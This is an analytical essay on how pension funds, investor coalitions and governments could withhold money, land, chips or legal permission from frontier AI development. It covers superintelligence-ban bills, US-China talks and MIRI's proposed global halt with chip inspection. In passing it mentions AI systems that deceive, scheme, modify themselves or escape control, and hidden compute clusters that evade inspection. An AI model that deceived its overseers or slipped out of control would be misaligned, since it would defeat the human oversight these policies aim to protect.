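An index fund buys the companies on a published list, roughly in proportion to their market value, so nobody at the fund decides whether a particular company deserves the money. Anthropic is due to join two such lists, the Russell 1000 on 14 December 2026 and the Nasdaq-100 a week later, according to Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026). A "fast entry" rule allows large new companies into the Nasdaq-100 after only 15 trading days, and SpaceX entered under this rule in July. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Eyes $12 Billion In Passive Buying On Nasdaq-100 Spot* (2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that funds tracking the Nasdaq-100 will have to buy more than $12 billion of Anthropic shares.

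That $12 billion will go to existing shareholders. The expected purchases may still have helped Anthropic, because investors will pay more in a first share sale if they know that index funds must soon buy the shares. A saver who has never heard of the company can therefore support its fundraising without giving it money directly.

An investor can exclude a company even from the indexed part of its portfolio. In May 2026 the Danish pension fund AkademikerPension, which manages $25 billion, said that it would not buy shares in SpaceX, an AI developer, in the offering, on the exchange or through its indexed holdings. Its investment chief, Anders Schelde, told the journalist Frances Schwartzkopff that SpaceX was "grossly overvalued" and that its governance was catastrophic, since Elon Musk would control about 80% of the votes. Without those two problems, he said, the fund would like to own it.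 He expected OpenAI to enter the fund's passive portfolio after a listing, assuming that it joined the relevant indices.

Other large funds have had similar doubts. Nieuws.nl's *Pensioenfonds waarschuwt voor Anthropic-waardering* reports that AustralianSuper, Australia's biggest pension fund, compared Anthropic's valuation with the internet bubble. The British fund People's Pension holds about 49% of its main global share portfolio in the United States, compared with about 64% in a leading world index, because a few technology companies dominate the American market. A big fund can therefore depart from the index. But an objection to the price disappears when the price falls, whereas a fund that fears for humanity should refuse the shares at any price.

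Funds whose managers pick shares had more choice in November, and they made different decisions. Portfolio's *Merész húzás az aktívan kezelt nyugdíjalapoktól* (2026) reports that seven Swedbank pension funds bought Anthropic shares in the offering and had wanted more. The shares make up about 0.3% of those funds' equities. Two Dutch funds, PMT and PME, will wait for their yearly reviews. Metro's *Koers AI-bedrijf Anthropic 34 procent omhoog bij recordbeursgang* (2026) reports that PMT could add Anthropic in May 2027 at the earliest, if the company meets the fund's criteria. By waiting, the Dutch funds provided Anthropic no money in the offering, just as they would have if they had refused to invest.

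American state and local pension funds held between $578 billion and $707 billion of shares in AI-related companies on 30 June 2026, or 9–11% of their assets, according to an estimate by the Equable Institute, a non-profit that studies these pensions. Some had not intended to own so much. Randazzo's *The Many Ways AI Will Reshape Pensions* describes how staff at Los Angeles County's $94 billion fund discovered that it had become concentrated in AI by accident. They put its exposure at anywhere from 8% to 19%, so the fund would have to decide what counts as an AI company before it could refuse to own one.

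Outsiders can check part of such a refusal. The Bond Buyer's *Are public pensions embracing AI too much* reports that 23 of the 25 largest public funds disclosed specific holdings for at least some of their listed shares. Funds disclose much less about private equity and shares held by outside managers. Filings list what a fund owned on a given date, so they don't show whether it bought the shares from the company or from another investor. A fund that wants others to believe its refusal would have to publish its purchases of new shares, bonds and stakes in private funding rounds, as well as its list of excluded companies.

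### Making capital conditional

Alex Friedman, co-founder of Novata, proposes that the largest investors act together. In *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda* (Irish Examiner), he notes that sovereign wealth funds, public pensions and large endowments manage more than $75 trillion. These institutions own so much of the economy that they would lose from a disaster anywhere, whereas a reckless company might gain from a risk that threatens everyone. He wants a founding group of these institutions to fund only those who meet agreed standards of AI oversight.

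Under Friedman's proposal, members would agree on what to measure and require every asset manager they employ to report it. An independent non-profit would combine the figures anonymously and publish benchmarks, and each member would disclose how its own exposure compares. Members would fund companies in high-risk fields only if those companies passed independent safety audits. Friedman models the data-sharing on the Insurance Services Office, which American insurers set up in 1971 to pool their loss records. He cites the Sullivan Principles of 1977 as a precedent for using capital as pressure. They set labour and civil rights standards for American companies in apartheid South Africa.

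The Sullivan Principles are an awkward precedent because Leon Sullivan, who wrote them, gave them up after ten years and called for a total boycott. Insurance is also an imperfect model, because insurers can estimate risk from millions of past losses and no such record exists for superintelligence. Friedman calls the risk quantifiable, but his benchmarks would measure how much money a member has in AI, not how dangerous the AI is. The safety audits would have to establish the danger, and he doesn't specify what a company must do to pass them.

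He also says the plan carries no antitrust risk. That is plausible for pooling anonymous data, but an agreement among investors to withhold money from companies that fail an audit looks more like a boycott. The investors would need legal advice before relying on the comparison with insurers.

The investors have less power than the $75 trillion suggests. Anthropic's share sale and private placement together initially raised $107.3 billion, about one seven-hundredth of that sum. A few wealthy funds that stayed outside the agreement could replace everything the members withheld. Chip and cloud companies, which profit when Anthropic buys from them, supplied $26 billion of the money raised.

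Members could still raise a developer's borrowing costs. Suppose Anthropic wanted to borrow $50 billion and their refusal raised its interest rate by half a percentage point. It would pay an extra $250 million a year, about a day and a half of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The company would accept an audit to avoid that cost, but it would not stop training for a year. Investors who attach conditions to their money can therefore obtain inspections and disclosure, which a developer can easily grant, but are unlikely to obtain a long pause. Lenders could write into their loan contracts a right to send in independent evaluators, which a company can't withdraw as easily as a voluntary pledge.

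The plan also depends on who joins. Norway's fund would be an obvious founding member because it invests for the long term and owns stakes in some 8,500 companies, but it suspended its exclusions when they might have applied to the technology giants. Many of the other candidates belong to governments that want AI for their economies or armed forces. Friedman turns to investors because he thinks states can't coordinate, yet the sovereign funds and public pensions in his founding group answer to those states.

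## How a state refuses, alone or with others

A government, like a pension fund, can decline to fund dangerous AI. It can also forbid anyone on its territory from building it, which no investor can do. Private companies pay for nearly all frontier development, so a government that only withholds its own money does not affect most of the work.

### What a state can withhold

The US government had power over gain-of-function research because its grants paid for so much of the biology. In AI, grants mainly support university work. Ending them would barely affect OpenAI and Anthropic, but it might badly harm academic research on AI safety.

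Defence contracts give a government more influence over companies. In June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a U.S. Senate bill on how the Department of Defense uses AI, *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (2026). But the conditions a department attaches to a purchase bind only companies that want to sell to it, so a developer can turn down the contract and keep its civilian customers.

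A state could also take a share of AI companies. Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and place the shares in a public fund. Sanders estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. One policy analyst called the idea "nutty", and others said it would drive companies abroad.

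Owning half the shares might not let the government stop a training run, since a company's founders may hold most of the votes, as Anthropic's do. The payments would also give voters a reason to want the work to continue. Paying $1,000 a year to each of about 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year, or 5% of the fund's estimated value, and the fund could hardly earn that from companies that had stopped growing.

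A state can affect private developers more directly by restricting land and electricity, because every developer needs data centres. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders drafted in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who announced it with him, wants the moratorium to last until there is a framework for the "existential harm AI poses to our society", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

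Many local governments already withhold land from data centres. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in the November midterm elections. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports about 33 of 45. The two may be counting different kinds of measure. Landes adds that these voters worried mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the results are poor evidence of support for stopping frontier research.

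| What the state withholds | Does this reach privately funded AI? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Hardly | Frontier developers don't depend on them |
| Defence contracts | Only companies that want the work | A developer can decline |
| Approval as a part-owner | Yes, if its shares carry enough votes | The state profits from continuing |
| Land and power | Yes, for new data centres | Existing ones can still train models, and companies can build abroad |
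| Exports of chips | Yes, in the countries it targets | Home developers carry on |

A moratorium on data centres would also stop those meant for ordinary cloud services, so a state that wants to refuse only dangerous AI has to forbid that AI directly.

### What the law allows in December 2026

The European Union has a strong power over finished models. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict its availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's recent revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion.

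The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and it exempts purely military AI. The Commission could therefore keep a dangerous model off the European market but could not use this power to stop anyone, even a company in Paris, from training it. A ban on sales reduces the reward for building a model but offers no protection from one that escapes during testing.

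American states have mainly required developers to disclose what they do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, roughly Anthropic's revenue for ten minutes. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Neither law requires a developer to get a licence before training a model.

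No federal law pauses frontier AI or bans superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, though it includes measures against national security risks. The White House accord of September is voluntary. Congress could still pass a licensing law, but the executive order suggests the president would probably oppose it.

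S. 2938, a milder bill than Sanders's, has been before the Senate since 2025. It would set up federal testing for AI systems whose training takes more than 10^26 operations. According to Congress Docket, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, and the bill counts scheming by an AI system as an incident. A testing law could give a government the evidence for a later refusal, and developers have less reason to fight it than to fight a ban.

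### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced it in the House the next day. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause other advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to regulate the AI development that follows.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the ban defines a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An outline from three weeks earlier, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), was broader. It included systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of domains, and systems that someone could easily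 modify to do so.

The change matters because a regulator could have argued that the broader definition already covered GPT-6 Astra. Under the narrower one, the regulator still has to count the domains. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that somebody would have to decide when improvements across enough abilities become unacceptable. Also, no one can test whether a system could disempower humanity before the system exists.

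The bill tries to deal with this by acting on earlier signs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify their own functions. Read strictly, the ban could remove products already on sale, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rates High in biology and chemistry.

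The pause instead uses computing power to define which systems it covers. According to The Standard, it applies to systems whose training takes at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the new department's secretary would adjust every year. Until the pause ended, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. People could keep using released models, but a developer that found a dangerous flaw in one might be unable to retrain it unless the law made an exception for repairs.

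The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. This condition is clearer than the one in the 2025 superintelligence statement, but it depends on whether the department is ready rather than whether AI is safe. Depending on their view of AI, a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or shorten it by hurrying through weak rules.

Afterwards, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

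Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could lose their authorisation, intellectual property and other assets. In their outline, Sanders and Casar compare these penalties with those for unauthorised nuclear weapons work, though Landes attributes the comparison to press coverage. Anyone who funded a forbidden project would face the penalties only if the law treated funding as part of the offence.

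Some employees of AI developers support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted a "more measured approach".

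### What happened after the midterms

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original sponsors, then wrote that a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence should top her party's agenda "on day 1". On 22 November she said this could not wait until 2027. Common Dreams reports that she was responding to a warning from Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. The same day, Sanders called on the new majority to pass the pause, the ban and the moratorium on data centres.

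On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) notes that only the president can legally declare one, so the speech changed nobody's legal duties. *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that the speech followed Dario Amodei's announcement that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models for fear of losing control of them. "Halting" could mean anything from a delay of a few weeks to an indefinite stop.

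Both versions of the bill were still in committee when Sanders spoke. They lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and he plans to reintroduce the bill in the next one. A Democratic majority can give it hearings and perhaps a vote. But ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 senators, and if Trump vetoed this one, overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers. Unless Trump or many Republicans change their minds, the bill is unlikely to become law before 2029.

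### The case against stopping alone

Trump treats AI as a winner-take-all race. According to Roll Call, he said in the week the bill appeared that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". His administration also argues that regulation would hold back innovation, and supporters of AI expect it to cure diseases and end scarcity.

The argument from growth is strong against a moratorium on data centres, which would stop companies from building capacity for businesses unrelated to frontier research. It is weaker against a ban on superintelligence, because no company sells superintelligence. A pause at 10^25 operations falls between the two. Companies could keep earning money from models they have already released but would lose the income from better ones.

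The argument from rivalry depends on the size of the American lead. Suppose Chinese developers are a year behind and continue at their present pace. An American pause of six months would halve the lead, and one of eighteen months would leave the United States six months behind. So if Trump is right that the lead is large, a short pause is less likely to lose it than he suggests. But the bill's pause has no time limit and would begin whether or not China agreed to anything.

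Casar acknowledges that some people in the technology industry object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to seek such an agreement. Congress could instead pass a pause that took effect only when China adopted the same limits and allowed inspection. That would address the objection about rivalry, but it would let China decide whether the United States paused.

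Advocates of restraint answer that a superintelligence nobody controls would threaten China too. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, supported a temporary global pause in a statement in Common Dreams, saying that "existential risk affects us all." The statistician Will Fithian wants the United States to stop training new frontier models at once and then negotiate with China.

As in the stag hunt described earlier, each state facing a shared danger holds back only if it is afraid enough of losing control and trusts the other to hold back too. Trump calls the technology almost entirely positive, so he may not be afraid enough. Governments therefore need to compare evidence about the danger before they can bargain over limits.

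### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting serious incidents. The two governments could not agree on a name for the dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's term for AI in general, while the Chinese announcement in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected a meeting by November.

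Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained its purpose on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. Sharing tests could matter because if both countries ran the same test on their own models and found the same dangerous ability, neither could easily dismiss the result as the other's propaganda.

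When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report, notes that officials still had to work out the details of the incident channel. Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" AI regulation.

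The United States had also tightened its restrictions on advanced chips days before the meeting, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. Such restrictions help an American pause by slowing the rival that might overtake the United States, but they also give China a reason to suspect that any limit the Americans propose is meant to keep it behind. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes the consultant George Chen as saying that it was easier to show results in farm trade. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

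Neither government has agreed to refuse anything under the dialogue. An incident channel helps after something has gone wrong. The nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow similarly reduced the risk of a misunderstanding but did not remove any warheads.

### Autonomous weapons

The most specific result from Shenzhen concerns weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also relies on Bessent's account. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only Xi's general remark about human control.

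If Bessent is right, the understanding goes further than the one Presidents Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the word "major" could still allow a drone to pick its own targets in a small engagement. A person can also take part in a decision by approving a list of a hundred targets in a minute.

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The state is the customer for such weapons, so it can refuse by not buying them. It doesn't have to define general intelligence or measure a training run, because it writes the weapon's specification. A company's refusal achieves less, because the armed forces can turn to another supplier, as they could when Google gave up its drone contract.

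States find this refusal hard because each fears facing an enemy whose weapons react faster than its own soldiers can. Inspection is also difficult, because a drone that waits for a human command may differ from one that doesn't only in its software, which an army could change after the inspectors leave.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of experts was to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference, due in November 2026. Many countries favour banning weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest. The group works by consensus, which gives every military power a veto.

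The UN General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons and three, including Russia, voted against. The resolution arranged further talks but did not bind any state. No treaty specifically banning autonomous weapons is in force, and even if all the experts accepted a text, it would bind only the states that later ratified it.

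### The halt and the off switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, wants governments to prepare for a far more complete refusal. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, distinguish an off switch from a halt. The off switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world stop frontier AI on demand. The halt is a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until researchers have justified confidence that they can resume without risking catastrophe. Barnett and Scher think this might take decades.

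They argue that even people who doubt the danger of losing control should want the off switch, because the same monitoring would help against terrorists and reckless states. Their agenda poses much of the design as research questions, about 400 in all. MIRI staff suggested specific rules in a draft treaty later in 2025, with the United States and China leading a coalition. Combined, the two documents suggest the following steps:

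1. **Find the chips.** Governments track AI chips from the factory onwards and bring every sizeable cluster into registered sites. The draft sets the limit at the power of 16 Nvidia H100s, an AI chip from 2022. This requires help from the few countries that make advanced chips, and a search for those already sold.
2. **Guard the models and methods.** Developers protect finished models and unpublished techniques from theft, since a thief could continue the work elsewhere. This requires much better security at every laboratory.
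3. **Limit the training.** Members forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and supervise those above 10^22. They also forbid research that would get around the limit. This requires a law in each country.
4. **Check the use.** Inspectors confirm that registered chips are doing what their owners declare. This requires access to data centres and some way to protect trade secrets.
5. **Respond to violations.** Each government punishes offenders at home, and the coalition acts together against a country that cheats or stays outside. This requires agreement on what counts as proof.
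6. **Decide when to resume.** Members need a standard of safety that scientists can apply, which nobody yet has.

The draft ignores very small clusters because they are too slow. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running at 40% of that speed would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations. A hidden cluster of 320 could do it in three months, using about as much electricity as 300 American homes. A run of 10^26 operations in the same three months would require 32,000 chips and some 40 megawatts, which is much harder to hide.

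Inspectors have a good method for checking registered chips, which the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. The chips would keep occasional snapshots of the model they are training. The developer would later hand over a record of the run, and inspectors would repeat a short stretch to see whether they get the same result. They would need to check only a sample of the chips. If 1% of the chips were doing forbidden work, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

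Sampling can't find a cluster that was never on the register. To find one, governments would have to rely on sales records, electricity use, satellite images, spies and whistleblowers. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for about two decades, and a secret AI project might need to stay hidden for only months.

Barnett and Scher compare their plan with three alternatives. In a US national project, the government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. The light-touch approach resembles present policy. Under the threat of sabotage, countries hold one another back by threatening to disrupt any project that gets too far ahead. The table gives their own ratings of the risks.

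| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These are the judgements of people who favour the first row and assume that the halt works. If one country secretly broke the halt, the danger of losing control could be the same as in a race, with fewer people watching. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that the plan would be difficult to implement, is "not a complete strategy", and would delay AI's benefits.

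### Whether a halt could last, and who might abuse it

Better training methods are the most serious technical obstacle to a halt, because they could make any fixed limit on computing obsolete within a few years. To maintain a halt for several decades, states would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary office computers, or stop people from finding better methods.

The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. This is a narrower form of Joy's relinquishment of knowledge, and it has the same weakness, because a researcher can work out an idea on paper and test it on a few machines. Prohibiting publication and closing the large laboratories would still slow progress considerably, since many improvements come from well-funded teams, but it probably would not halt progress for thirty years.

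The threat of sabotage would require less trust, but it would work only if a laboratory's security were good enough to keep terrorists out and poor enough for rival governments to see what it is doing and interfere. If a laboratory were becoming too secure, its rivals might attack while they still could.

A halt also gives governments new powers that they could abuse. Inspectors who enter a rival's data centre might copy its secrets. A government with a register of every large cluster could, in the name of safety, cut off a newspaper or an opposition party that depended on one. Officials might also exempt their own armed forces, so that military AI advanced while private AI stopped. A world body able to forbid AI development would add the danger of concentrated power. Barnett and Scher themselves rate the risk of a lasting bad regime no lower under a halt than under today's light regulation.

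Some of these problems have remedies. Inspectors could work in mixed teams from rival countries and see only what they need to confirm a declaration, and a court could review any order to shut down a cluster. An exemption for armed forces has no such remedy, because military projects are the ones rivals would fear most and governments would be least willing to let inspectors see.

Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein as saying that there is no risk of superintelligence and that the danger comes from the people who control the technology. Someone who shares her view has little reason to trust governments with an off switch for AI, but a ban on AI for mass surveillance would address her concern without giving them one.
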